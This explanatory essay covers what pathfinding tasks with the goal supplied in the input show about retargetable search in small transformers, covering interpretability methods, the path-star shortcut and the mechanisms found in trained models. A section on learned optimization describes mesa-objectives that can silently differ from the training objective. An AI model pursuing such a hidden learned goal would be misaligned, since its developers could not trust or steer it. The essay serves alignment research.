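# What goal-as-input pathfinding tasks can and cannot show about retargetable search

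## What does a pathfinding task contain, and what does it mean to retarget a search?

Pathfinding is a common test task for small neural networks. The network receives a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges (here, one-way edges), and must name the nodes that lead from a start node to a goal node. Some researchers use the task to study whether a trained network searches, meaning it works through possible routes until one reaches the goal. The task suits them because they can generate as many new graphs as they like, they know the right answers, and a network small enough to analyze in detail can learn it.

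The network nearly always receives the goal node as part of its input, and changing the goal node changes the route. Whether this means the network contains a search that someone could point at other goals depends on what the task supplies and on what "retarget" means. Writers on the subject have used the word in several different ways.

### One training example

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example graph with four edges and two routes out of node 3, one through node 7 to node 2 and the other through node 6 to node 0. The network receives all this as a row of ten numbers. Each number is a token, the unit in which such networks read and produce text.

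| Tokens | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 7 | an edge from 3 to 7 |
| 6 0 | an edge from 6 to 0 |
| 7 2 | an edge from 7 to 2 |
| 3 6 | an edge from 3 to 6 |
| 0 | the goal token |
| 3 | the start node |
| 6 | first step of the path, which the network must predict |
| 0 | second step, which the network must predict; the path has reached the goal |

The goal token is the input token that names the node the path must reach. Only its position, ninth in the row, marks it as a goal. If a 2 replaces the 0 there and the other nine tokens stay the same, the correct answer becomes 7, 2. Redirection occurs when a trained model changes its path in this way after a change to the goal token alone.

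In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on 16-node trees. They keep the same order of edge list, goal, root and path. They give each node two tokens, one for when it is at the tail of an edge and one for when it is at the head, and they shuffle each edge list so that the model cannot rely on the order of the edges. A tree has only one path between two nodes, so every prompt has one right answer.

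Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, add a marker after each edge and another between the goal and the root. Their model must also write out a whole depth-first search, including wrong turns. It moves forward to an unvisited child, steps back to the parent at a dead end, and stops when it reaches the goal or returns to the root with nothing left to try. In the other two formats, the model outputs only the finished route, so any searching has to happen without being written out.

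In all three formats the goal comes before the start node. The model predicts the first step from the position of the start node, using only what has appeared in the row up to that point, so a goal placed later could not affect that prediction.

### How the network works, and how researchers look inside it

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention part brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. This running vector is the residual stream. Brinkmann and colleagues write it as

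$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *i* is the position, *ℓ* the layer, *a* the output of attention and *m* the output of the feed-forward part. Since the layers only ever add, the vector at any depth is a sum of everything that earlier components wrote. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for examining language models, treats this as the fact that makes the analysis possible.

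After the final layer, the network turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps in a row the model can take before it outputs a token. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, count this limit among the reasons to doubt that a transformer would learn a textbook search algorithm. In the example above, the model must work out in a single pass through its layers that 6 leads to node 0 and 7 does not.

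Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix what each layer computes, so as to lower the loss

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training raises the probability of each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. The model is always given the true path so far, even where it would have gone wrong itself. This procedure doesn't label the ninth token as a goal or require a search, so a model that predicts the right nodes by some other means does just as well.

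Studies in this literature often use two tools for looking inside a network. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read specific information from the network's activations, the vectors it computes on a particular input. For example, researchers might train a probe to identify the goal from the residual stream at the start node's position after some layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that read "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero. Such a probe may instead have detected the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety.

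Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. An experimenter runs the model on the original example, with goal 0, and saves its activations, then runs it with goal 2 and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the model's next step changes back from 7 to 6, that activation carries information that helps determine the step. Brinkmann and colleagues measure such effects as a difference between two logits, here the score for 6 minus the score for 7. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes this direction, which looks for activations that restore the original behaviour, from the reverse, which puts activations from the altered run into the original run and looks for those that break it.

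Overwriting the vector at the goal token's position before the first layer has exactly the same effect as changing the token in the input, so it gives no further way to redirect the search. Patches in later layers, or at other positions, can show where the information about the goal has moved.

### When does a change of goal count as retargeting?

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent qualifies because it still converges on the right number if someone overwrites its current estimate mid-run.

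An optimizing system is retargetable if a microscopic perturbation can turn it into one with a different target set. In Flint's example, altering a few key memory registers makes a vase-moving robot carry the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not retargetable, because a tiny change generally won't send it to another spot. A tree lies in between, because retargeting it would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

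The robot's goal is stored in its own memory registers, whereas a pathfinding transformer's goal is in the prompt. If "the system" means the network and its weights, changing the goal token leaves the system unchanged and only gives it a new problem. If it means the computer with both the network and the prompt loaded, the goal token is a few bits in the system's memory, and changing it is a very small perturbation. Flint insists on analysing the complete physical system, never an inert part of it, which favours including the prompt.

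Whether the edit changes the target still depends on how we describe the target set, and two descriptions fit the same machine. If the target set is "runs in which the path ends at node 0", the edit changes the target. If it is "runs in which the path ends at whatever node the ninth token names", the edit changes the starting point and leaves the target unchanged.

It is also unclear whether these models are optimizing systems in Flint's sense. Flint lists a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an AI system that is not one. The definition also requires a system to recover from disturbance, and the common formats leave little room for that. In the four-edge graph above, or in a tree whose edges all run downwards, a wrong turn leaves no route to the goal. Ma and Sojoudi's format is an exception because it lets the model step back.

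### Optimizers as a matter of internal structure

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw the line inside the machine. A system is an optimizer, on their definition, if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. They call this "a property of its internal structure" and deny that it is a property of input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm; its designer did the searching. (Flint excludes the bottle cap too, for a different reason: water that has got out shows no tendency to go back in.)

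Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, and the criterion by which it selects a network the base objective. If the selected network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between its possible outputs the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever worked in training, and the two can differ. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training record would be the same either way. Often the learned network will not search, so it will have no mesa-objective.

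"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a separate term, behavioral objective, for what a system appears to be optimizing, judging by its behavior. An accurate pathfinding model has a behavioral objective, since it appears to be trying to reach the node that the goal token names. Its base objective is the next-token loss, which is defined without reference to reaching a node. Whether it has a mesa-objective depends on the algorithm in its layers, so one model could have a mesa-objective while another with identical outputs does not.

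### Why anyone wants a search to retarget

The practical interest comes largely from a proposal by John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Wentworth's plan, "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the thing developers want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
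2. Find its retargetable internal search process.
3. Rewire that search, or set its input state, so that it aims at the concept.

The plan assumes that the AI has formed a usable concept of the right kind and that training has produced a general-purpose search. Wentworth concedes that someone would still have to choose the right target, and that the plan does not look robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

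Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. The process need not list complete plans and check each one. Wentworth illustrates retargetability with path-finding algorithms such as A\*, which accept any start and end point in a graph. NicholasKees and janus likewise say that the target of a general-purpose search must be an input and cannot be built in.

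A transformer that finds paths to any named node resembles the retargetable search in this account, but the experimenter sets its goal through the input of the whole network. Wentworth wants to set the input of a search *inside* the network, which requires first finding the search and the place where it takes its goal. The goals in a pathfinding task also differ only in their destination. Accepting any node as a destination doesn't show that a model could look for the longest path, or for one that avoids node 7.

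Retargeting also has to leave the system competent, and commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* disagreed about whether it would. Rohin Shah objected that A\* relies on a heuristic, an estimate of which directions look promising, and that a new goal would need a new heuristic. Wentworth answered that many heuristics depend on the surroundings and hardly at all on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is useful between any two points in a maze. Another commenter pointed out that the chess program Stockfish's tables of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth's reply is convincing for graphs, where much of the work of relating edges to one another is the same for any destination, but less convincing for a system that training has tuned to one kind of success. Shah also doubted that a search subroutine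 which receives its goals from elsewhere has a mesa-objective at all.

### Three places for a goal, and three claims

A goal can be in a network's input, its activations or its weights. *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* (Paul Colognese, 2024) illustrates two of these with an imaginary thermostat, a tiny network with two hidden units. One unit measures how far the room is below the target temperature, and the other measures how far it is above. The larger value decides between heating and cooling. The target is stored in the units' biases, which are constants that count as part of the weights. Colognese then imagines a version in which a second input sets the target. Both versions could hold a room at 20 degrees equally well, so someone who watched only the room could not tell them apart. A goal in the weights is also not always easy to read off. Scaling up the hidden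 units' weights and biases, and scaling down the output weights to match, changes the numbers in the network but not how the thermostat behaves.

The remaining place a network could store its goal is its activations. It could infer its current goal from what it observes and keep it in the residual stream. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) looked for such a goal in an agent that plays a simplified Minecraft. Probes on the agent's activations predicted its next aims no better than probes on its raw observations. But copying between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights from a version retrained on another reward made it pursue that reward.

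Three claims about a pathfinding model correspond to these places, and people easily confuse them. The weakest is that the input can redirect the model, so that changing the goal token changes the path. Anyone can check this from the model's inputs and outputs. A further claim is that the model has a separate goal representation, an internal variable that the rest of the computation reads and that carries the goal but nothing about the graph or path. This claim is about activations, so supporting it requires probes and patching. The third claim is that the model has a fixed internal objective, a criterion held in the weights that the network uses to choose between outcomes whatever goal the input names.

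None of these implies the others. A thermostat whose target is stored in its biases has something like a fixed objective, but no input for changing it. A lookup table listing the right path for every possible prompt would redirect perfectly, but it would have no internal goal variable and no criterion for choosing anything.

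## Why does every accurate model change its path when the goal token changes?

Each goal in a pathfinding graph has its own correct path, so a model that answers correctly for every goal must give different answers for different goals. Two short calculations make this precise. One gives the highest score a model could reach without using the goal token, and the other derives a guarantee about goal swaps from ordinary test accuracy.

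### How well could a model do without the goal token?

Suppose a program generates a graph *G* with a start node *s* and then picks a goal *g* at random. A model that ignores *g* gives the same answer whatever the program picked. It is right only when its answer happens to fit the goal, so the best it can do is give the answer that fits most often. The average of this best score over all graphs is the goal-blind limit, the highest accuracy a model could reach on the task while ignoring the goal token:

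$$\text{goal-blind limit} = \mathbb{E}_{(G,s)}\left[\max_{y}\; P_g(y \text{ is correct} \mid G, s)\right]$$

Here *y* ranges over the possible answers. Guessing at random among several answers doesn't help, because such a guess is right no more often than the best of those answers. A model that scores above the limit must therefore use the goal token on at least some graphs.

Suppose a tree has R leading to A and B, A leading to C and D, and C leading to E and F. The start is R, and the four leaves B, D, E and F are equally likely as goals. The correct first step is A for three of the goals and B for the other, so a model that always steps to A gets 3/4 of first steps right. But a model that always gives the same whole path is right at most 1/4 of the time, because each goal has a different path.

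A model with no information about the goal could reach 75% first-step accuracy on this tree, so that score is not evidence of partial success. First steps are also a poor test of redirection. When the goal changes from D to E, the correct first step is still A, and the paths separate only after that.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the stricter measure and count an answer as correct only if the whole path matches. Their model got 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees right. With random leaves as goals, expected accuracy on any one tree without the goal token is at most 1 divided by its number of leaves. If all 16-node binary trees are equally likely, this limit averages between 20% and 25%, far below the model's accuracy.

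The calculation treats the order of the edge list as part of *G*. If the program always listed the edges on the correct path first, a model could work out the goal from the order, and the limit would rise to 100%. Shuffling the edges prevents this.

### What does accuracy guarantee about a swap?

Exceeding the limit shows only that the goal token matters somewhere. Test accuracy also shows how often a swap must work. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of test prompts exactly right. Take one graph and draw two goals for it independently, which gives two prompts that differ only in the goal token. Each prompt, taken alone, is an ordinary test prompt, so the model gets it wrong with probability 1 − *a*. The chance that it gets at least one of them wrong is then at most 2(1 − *a*), which leaves

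$$P(\text{right on both}) \;\geq\; 1 - 2(1-a) \;=\; 2a - 1$$

With the published accuracy of 99.7%, this comes to 99.4%. Two correct paths to different leaves end at different nodes, so the paths must differ. Anyone who knew the accuracy could therefore have predicted the result of a redirection experiment on this model, apart from a small sampling error in the 99.7%.

Two independent draws pick the same goal a quarter of the time on the example tree, so an experimenter would normally force the goals to differ. The bound still holds in that case, because each goal on its own is equally likely to be any of the leaves. It also holds whatever computation the model uses, so it can't help identify that computation.

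The bound assumes that swapped prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Swapping one random leaf for another meets this assumption, but swapping a leaf for an inner node doesn't. On the example tree, the correct path to C is A, C, but a model trained only on leaf goals might continue to E, and a score of 99.7% on leaf goals wouldn't rule that out. The bound also doesn't cover swapping the goal partway along a path. If the model has already stepped to A and the goal then becomes B, no correct continuation exists.

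The guarantee can also fail completely. Suppose the program always chose the leaf furthest from the root as the goal, in trees where only one leaf is furthest. The graph would then determine the goal, so the goal-blind limit would be 100% and a perfectly accurate model could ignore the goal token. Such a model might not change its path at all when the goal token is swapped. The test wouldn't reveal this, because it would only contain prompts where the goal is the furthest leaf.

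### A table that redirects perfectly

On a single known graph, a model needs only a very simple mechanism to change its path when the goal changes. The table below gives the correct next node on the example tree for every pair of current node and goal that can occur on a correct path.

| Current node | Goal B | Goal D | Goal E | Goal F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | B | A | A | A |
| A | – | D | C | C |
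| C | – | – | E | F |

A program can look up its current node and goal in a table with nine entries, then move to the node listed. It reaches every goal and changes its path correctly after every goal swap, without comparing routes or containing an edge list. Someone worked out the routes beforehand and stored the results in the table.

No redirection test on this tree could distinguish the table from a program that searches. A test on a new tree could, because the table's entries would be wrong for it. A model could in principle store a separate table for each graph, but Brinkmann and colleagues' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled 16-node binary trees, and their training set had 150,000, so nearly all the test trees would have no table.

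New node labels alone are a weaker test than new trees. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a form of memorization that ignores labels, in which the model learns where the answer is in the list for each order of the edges and copies whatever label is there. The example tree's six edges can appear in 720 orders, which makes 2,880 cases with four goals. In a training set of 150,000 relabelled copies, each case would appear about fifty times, so a model could succeed on labels it had never seen together by memorizing positions. Memorizing positions is impractical for a 16-node tree, because its 15 edges have about 1.3 trillion orders for each shape of tree.

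Success on unseen graphs is therefore the evidence against a stored table, if the graphs are large and varied enough. It doesn't show which general method the model uses. Brinkmann and colleagues' model works mostly backwards from the goal, but other methods would give the same answers.

### A task on which redirection fails

A model may not learn to use the goal token in its prompt. The best-known example is the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to be as simple as possible. The graph has *d* arms extending from a central start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The model must write out the arm that leads to the goal. Its only real decision is the first step, because after that every node has a single outgoing edge.

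They trained models on 200,000 such graphs, with shuffled edges and node labels drawn from 100 possibilities, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. When each arm had five nodes, counting the start, a small transformer trained from scratch got 49.8% of paths right with two arms, 19.1% with five and 8.1% with ten. GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, did about the same. All three could fit their training data for each number of arms. On new graphs, the models followed an arm correctly but chose it at random.

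Random choice gives an accuracy of 1/*d*, which is also the goal-blind limit, since every arm is equally likely to hold the goal. At this accuracy, the 2*a* − 1 bound does not guarantee any path changes. With two arms, the accuracy is one half and the bound is zero. A model that always picks the same arm on a given graph would be right for one goal and wrong for the other on every swap.

A model whose accuracy is at the limit may still use the goal token. If it picked an arm by an arbitrary rule involving the goal's label, it would often change its path after a swap but still be right only 1/*d* of the time. A redirection test therefore has to check that the new path ends at the new goal, not just that the path changed.

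### The shortcut behind the failure

The cause is that next-token training always gives the model the true path so far. In a path-star graph, the model can then predict every node after the first by finding the edge that leaves the previous node and copying its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

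Calculating the goal-blind limit one step at a time shows how much the two graphs differ. These are the limits when the model has the correct path so far:

| Prediction | Example tree | Path-star graph with *d* arms |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 3/4 | 1/*d* |
| Second step | 2/3 | 1 |
| Third step | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole path | 1/4 | 1/*d* |

A model needs the goal at every junction of the tree but only once on the star, where it can predict all the later nodes perfectly without the goal. On a two-arm star, a model that chooses an arm at random still gets 87.5% of individual nodes right when the path has four nodes to predict, so a score averaged over nodes would hide its failure to use the goal.

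Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that their models had learned the shortcut. They gave each model a randomly chosen first node and let it continue. On stars with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not the goal was there.

This explains the later nodes, but the first node also counts towards the training loss, so a model could lower its loss by learning to predict it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is very hard once the model uses the shortcut to predict the rest of the path. To find the first node, a model must chain several steps together, for example by moving back from the goal one edge at a time. If it gets any step wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so partial progress does not lower the loss. With |*C*| candidate operations for each of *l* steps, there are |*C*|^*l* combinations to try. They add that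 the problem becomes much easier if training favours repeating one operation, since that leaves only |*C*| options.

They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which removes the shortcut. Its accuracy stayed at chance, at 50.2% on two arms and 18.9% on five. On their account, the shortcut prevents learning by using up the training signal from the later nodes, which could otherwise have taught the model how to trace an arm. Distraction from the first node doesn't explain the failure, because the model also fails when the shortcut is removed.

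### What makes the task learnable

The simplest fix is to have the model write the path backwards. Each step from the goal towards the start has only one possible edge, so the model can find the whole path by following edges. The small transformer's accuracy rose to at least 99.7% on stars with two, five and ten arms. Another fix is to replace the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens during training, so the model has nothing to copy. With this change, GPT-2 Large reached 99.0% accuracy on five arms and 97.8% on ten, but it failed with twenty arms or with arms of twenty nodes. Models trained from scratch mostly failed too.

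In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) tried something close to training directly on redirection. There are so many possible graphs that a random training set almost never contains the same one with two different goals, so a model can fit its training data through accidental associations between the goal's label and other labels in the graph. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal and a different correct arm. This raised the share of successful training runs on two-arm stars from 36% to 100% for a transformer in which each position has access to all the others. A standard language model, in which each position has access only to earlier ones, stopped overfitting on stars with three or more arms but never rose above chance, so the added examples were not enough to teach it how the answer depends on the goal.

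In a later paper, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got standard language models to learn small path-star tasks through several minor changes:

- hiding or replacing some of the path's nodes during training
- adding a loss for predicting nodes further ahead
- training on tree-shaped graphs and testing on stars
- choosing goals from anywhere along an arm
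- mixing arms of different lengths

Frydenlund argues that each change gives the model easier versions of the same problem to learn from. For instance, a goal two edges from the start requires only part of the chain needed for a distant goal. This weakens the case against next-token training in general, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had suggested might also fail at tasks such as planning a story. But none of the changes worked reliably as the number or length of the arms grew.

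Results on other graphs fit this explanation. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next node towards a goal. Their most successful training set removed the usual shortcuts and mixed easy problems with ones that required looking up to 20 steps ahead. The model was almost perfect on held-out graphs of several kinds, including stars, but larger graphs were harder to learn and adding parameters didn't solve that. Huang and colleagues compared stars with trees that branch at every step. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% on two-arm stars however much data they used, but improved with more data on the trees. On a tree, the model can't get past the later junctions by copying, so training on those nodes still helps it learn how the goal determines the route.

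Huang and colleagues also trained models to predict several future nodes at once. With one extra node, accuracy on two-arm stars reached 100%. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested larger stars, with five arms of five nodes. Models trained to predict four tokens at once failed, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved the task perfectly. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on stars of that size from diffusion models, which don't have to fill in blanked-out tokens from left to right, though some training runs stalled. Ordinary left-to-right models stayed at about 20%, the goal-blind limit for five arms.

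*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) found that models can learn the task under next-token training when the goal is close to the start. Each model predicted only the first node and trained on arms of a single length. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded when the goal was three edges away and failed at four. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had four edges, so the results agree where they overlap. Among larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five edges after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. Models trained instead to write out the steps back from the goal solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

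In that study's training curves, accuracy first rises to chance, the goal-blind limit, as the model learns to name any neighbour of the start node. The model then either learns how the goal determines the correct arm, and its accuracy on new graphs jumps to nearly 100%, or memorizes the training graphs, and its accuracy on new graphs stays at chance. If the goal were swapped, the path would lead to the new goal in the first case and succeed no more often than chance in the second. The accuracy curve already distinguishes these cases, so when new goals are drawn in the same way as the test goals, redirection is a check that the model has learned the task.

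## What computations can produce that change of path?

Several different methods can make a model's path follow the goal token. Researchers have found some by analyzing trained networks. They have shown that others are possible by setting a network's weights by hand or by proving that training leads to them. The example tree from the last section is small enough to follow each method step by step. In it, R leads to A and B, A leads to C and D, and C leads to E and F. Every method below reaches E when the goal token is E and B when it is B, but the goal affects a different part of the computation in each.

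Most of that computation happens in the attention heads in each layer. A head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at other positions and copies information mainly from those that match best. Its weights determine what counts as a match and what it copies. Most language models have a causal mask that stops each position from copying from later ones, so nothing computed at positions before the goal token can depend on the goal.

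### Searching back from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues explain in detail how their 99.7%-accurate tree model finds its paths. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, which is small enough to examine each head individually. They found that it mostly uses backward chaining, stepping from the goal back towards the start. The training data contained only paths from root to goal, so the model developed this order without seeing examples of it.

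For each edge, the attention head in the first layer copies the tail node into the position of the head node, so that one vector holds the whole edge. A linear probe for the edge at that position had an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, where 1 is perfect. The attention head also copies the goal into the positions of the path, including the final position, where the model makes its next prediction. The F1 score of a probe for the goal there rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

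The later layers then climb the tree, using what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the previous layer wrote at the final position, finds the edge that leads into it, and copies that edge's tail to the final position. With R as the start node, the layers would write these nodes on the example tree:

| | Goal B | Goal D | Goal E | Goal F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
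| Layer 1 | B | D | E | F |
| Layer 2 | R | A | C | C |
| Layer 3 | – | R | A | A |
| Layer 4 | – | – | R | R |

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so by layer 4 the final vector for goal E contains E, C, A and R. The correct next step is A, the node just before R in the column. After the model outputs A, it climbs from E again at the new final position to find the step after A.

Changing the goal does not change the vectors at the edge positions, because the edges come before the goal in the prompt. It changes only the column of nodes at the final position, and sometimes only part of that column. For example, goals E and F give different nodes in layer 1 but the same nodes from layer 2 onwards.

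#### How strong is the evidence for the climb?

The main test is causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input that should be equivalent if the researchers' explanation is right. Suppose two trees have different goals, but C is one edge above the goal in both. If the head in layer 2 only writes the node one edge above the goal, its output on one tree should work equally well on the other. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps in each layer. For the head in layer *ℓ*, they used pairs of trees with the same node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal. They scored the result as

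$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where the three losses belong to the model after the swap, a model that gives every token the same score, and the intact model. A result of 1 means that the swap did no harm. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1.

This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it tests what the model uses. It also suggests that each head's output carries little else that the model uses, since the two trees can differ in every other way. For the first two layers, Brinkmann and colleagues also confirmed the mechanism from the weights. In later layers, the feed-forward parts made that analysis intractable, so the evidence for those deduction heads depends on the scrubbing result.

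#### Goals more than five edges away

A six-layer model can climb at most five edges from the goal, because the first layer only copies the goal. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel, at the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as the commas between edges. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. At each one, the model copies in a node of the tree as a subgoal and climbs from there.

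Suppose the path runs from node 1 to node 7 in numerical order. After four layers, the final position holds 7, 6, 5 and 4. If a register started from node 4, it holds 4, 3, 2 and 1. The two stretches share node 4, so the model can merge them and identify node 2 as the next step.

The model sets each register's subgoal before the goal appears in the prompt. The subgoal depends mostly on how the register's position matches the vectors for particular node labels. The register at position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, whatever the tree, but it starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the edge list. The registers therefore hold the same stretches of path under every goal, and the goal matters only when the model merges one of these stretches with the climb at the final position.

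A probe could read these stretches from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model uses them, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' activations with those from other trees. This had no effect on the model's predictions for paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. Because predictions on long paths still did not depend entirely on the registers, the researchers looked for a further mechanism.

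#### A rule that ignores the goal

In the last two layers, the model also raises the scores of the current node's children if they are not leaves. The heads apply three simple adjustments, leaving out any edge that starts at the current node:

- Each edge lowers the score of the node it leads to.
- Each edge raises the score of the node it comes from.
- Each node already on the path has its own score lowered.

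Suppose each adjustment is worth one point and the current node is R. A gains two points from its edges to C and D. C gains two and loses one, B stays at zero, and all the other nodes lose a point. A therefore scores highest whatever the goal is. Moving to A is correct when the goal is D, E or F and wrong when it is B, which matches the 75% accuracy that a model could achieve on this first step without the goal.

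In practice, the backward climb handles goals this close. The rule matters for distant goals, where it is a reasonable guess. If the goal is a leaf more than five edges away, the correct next node can't be a leaf. A long path also leaves few of the tree's 16 nodes for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to identify the current node's children from the final position. The probes' F1 score was 0.00 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. When they repeated the causal scrubbing but left this rule and the registers intact, the model kept most of its performance at all path lengths. So even if the model produces a correct path after a goal swap, some of the steps may have come from a rule that never used the goal.

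The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model trained on shuffled lists. Preliminary checks suggested that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different tokens acting as registers. The analysis also covers only one trained network. Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier work on another task in which small changes to the training setup led to different algorithms, so another model with the same accuracy may work differently.

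### Working out what every node can reach

A network could instead work out which nodes can be reached from every node in the graph, and use the goal only at the end to choose between the current node's children. Saparov and colleagues proposed this algorithm for their trained models. Each node's vector stores a set of reachable nodes. In each layer, a node's set absorbs the sets of nodes at its edge, so the distance it covers can double. On the example tree, the sets would grow like this:

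| Node | At the start | After one merge | After two merges | After three merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | R, A, B | R, A, B, C, D | all seven nodes |
| A | A | A, C, D | A, C, D, E, F | A, C, D, E, F |
| C | C | C, E, F | C, E, F | C, E, F |
| B, D, E or F | itself | itself | itself | itself |

To move from R towards E, the network picks the child of R whose set contains E. After two merges, A's set contains E and B's does not, so it picks A. If the goal is B, it picks B. The table is the same for both goals, and only the final comparison changes. This method also needs fewer layers than climbing one edge per layer, because the distance covered can double with each merge.

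#### What did the trained models do?

Saparov and colleagues studied six-layer models trained on up to 883 million generated graphs with at most 41 nodes. For each of 2,000 test problems, they changed individual attention weights to find which ones affected the answer. They then changed parts of the input to find what each of those weights depended on, and used the results to map how information moved through the layers.

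Saparov and colleagues counted a problem as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, a chain of merges carried that node's information to the model's final position. This held for almost all problems in the trained models, but not in an untrained control model. Many merges were smaller than they could have been, which the researchers use to explain why a model trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could handle 13 or 14 steps but no more.

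These results are good evidence that the models merge stretches of path, but weaker evidence that a model does so for every node and uses the goal only at the end. The test checks for merges only along the correct path, and the map leaves out any attention step that doesn't contribute to the answer, so these results can't show what happens at nodes on other branches.

Sets that run in either direction also pass the test. A node's vector might store the nodes it can reach or the nodes that can reach it, and the second would allow a search back from the goal. Saparov and colleagues also counted attention steps that copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. Their models have no causal mask, so the goal could influence the vectors at the edge positions from the first layer onwards. Comparing those vectors under two goals would show whether it does.

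#### A network built to leave the goal until last

Ma and Sojoudi describe a network that definitely works this way, because they chose its weights by hand and proved what it computes. It has *k* layers, where *k* is at least three, and carries out a depth-first search with some ability to look ahead:

1. The first layer stores both ends of each edge in one vector and copies the goal to every position.
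2. The second layer gives each edge a list of the nodes within one step of its head. It also gives two points to each unvisited child of the current node and one point to the node's parent.
3. Each further layer, except the last, doubles the distance that the lists cover.
4. A "goal reachability" head in the last layer checks which lists contain the goal. If an unvisited child of the current node has such a list, it gets four more points.

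With three layers, the list for the edge from R to A contains A, C and D, and the list for the edge from R to B contains only B. If the goal is D, A scores six points and B scores two. If the goal is B, A scores two and B scores six. If the goal is E, neither list contains it, so both children score two and the network chooses between them by their labels. With a fourth layer, A's list also contains E and F, so A gets the extra points when the goal is E.

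The goal is present at every position from the first layer, but the network makes no use of it until the last. A goal swap leaves all the lists and the ordinary search scores unchanged. The look-ahead distance is

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

edges, or nine for a six-layer network. The check gives only a yes or no answer, so the network may choose a longer route when two children both lead to the goal within this distance.

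This is a proof that such weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi don't prove that training would find them.

#### A search in which the goal only decides when to stop

Ma and Sojoudi's proofs about training cover only a simpler, two-layer network with no look-ahead. One head favours unvisited children of the current node, and the other favours the node's parent. Neither head reads the goal, which only determines where the written search stops.

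If the network visits children in alphabetical order, its complete walk through the example tree is R, A, C, E, C, F, C, A, D, A, R, B. This is the same for every goal, and only the stopping point changes:

| Goal | Moves before stopping |
|---|---|
| E | 3 |
| F | 5 |
| D | 8 |
| B | 11 |

Every walk ends at the right node, so a test that checks only the last node would count this as perfect redirection, even though the goal doesn't influence any move. Comparing the complete outputs would reveal this, because each shorter walk is the beginning of the longer ones.

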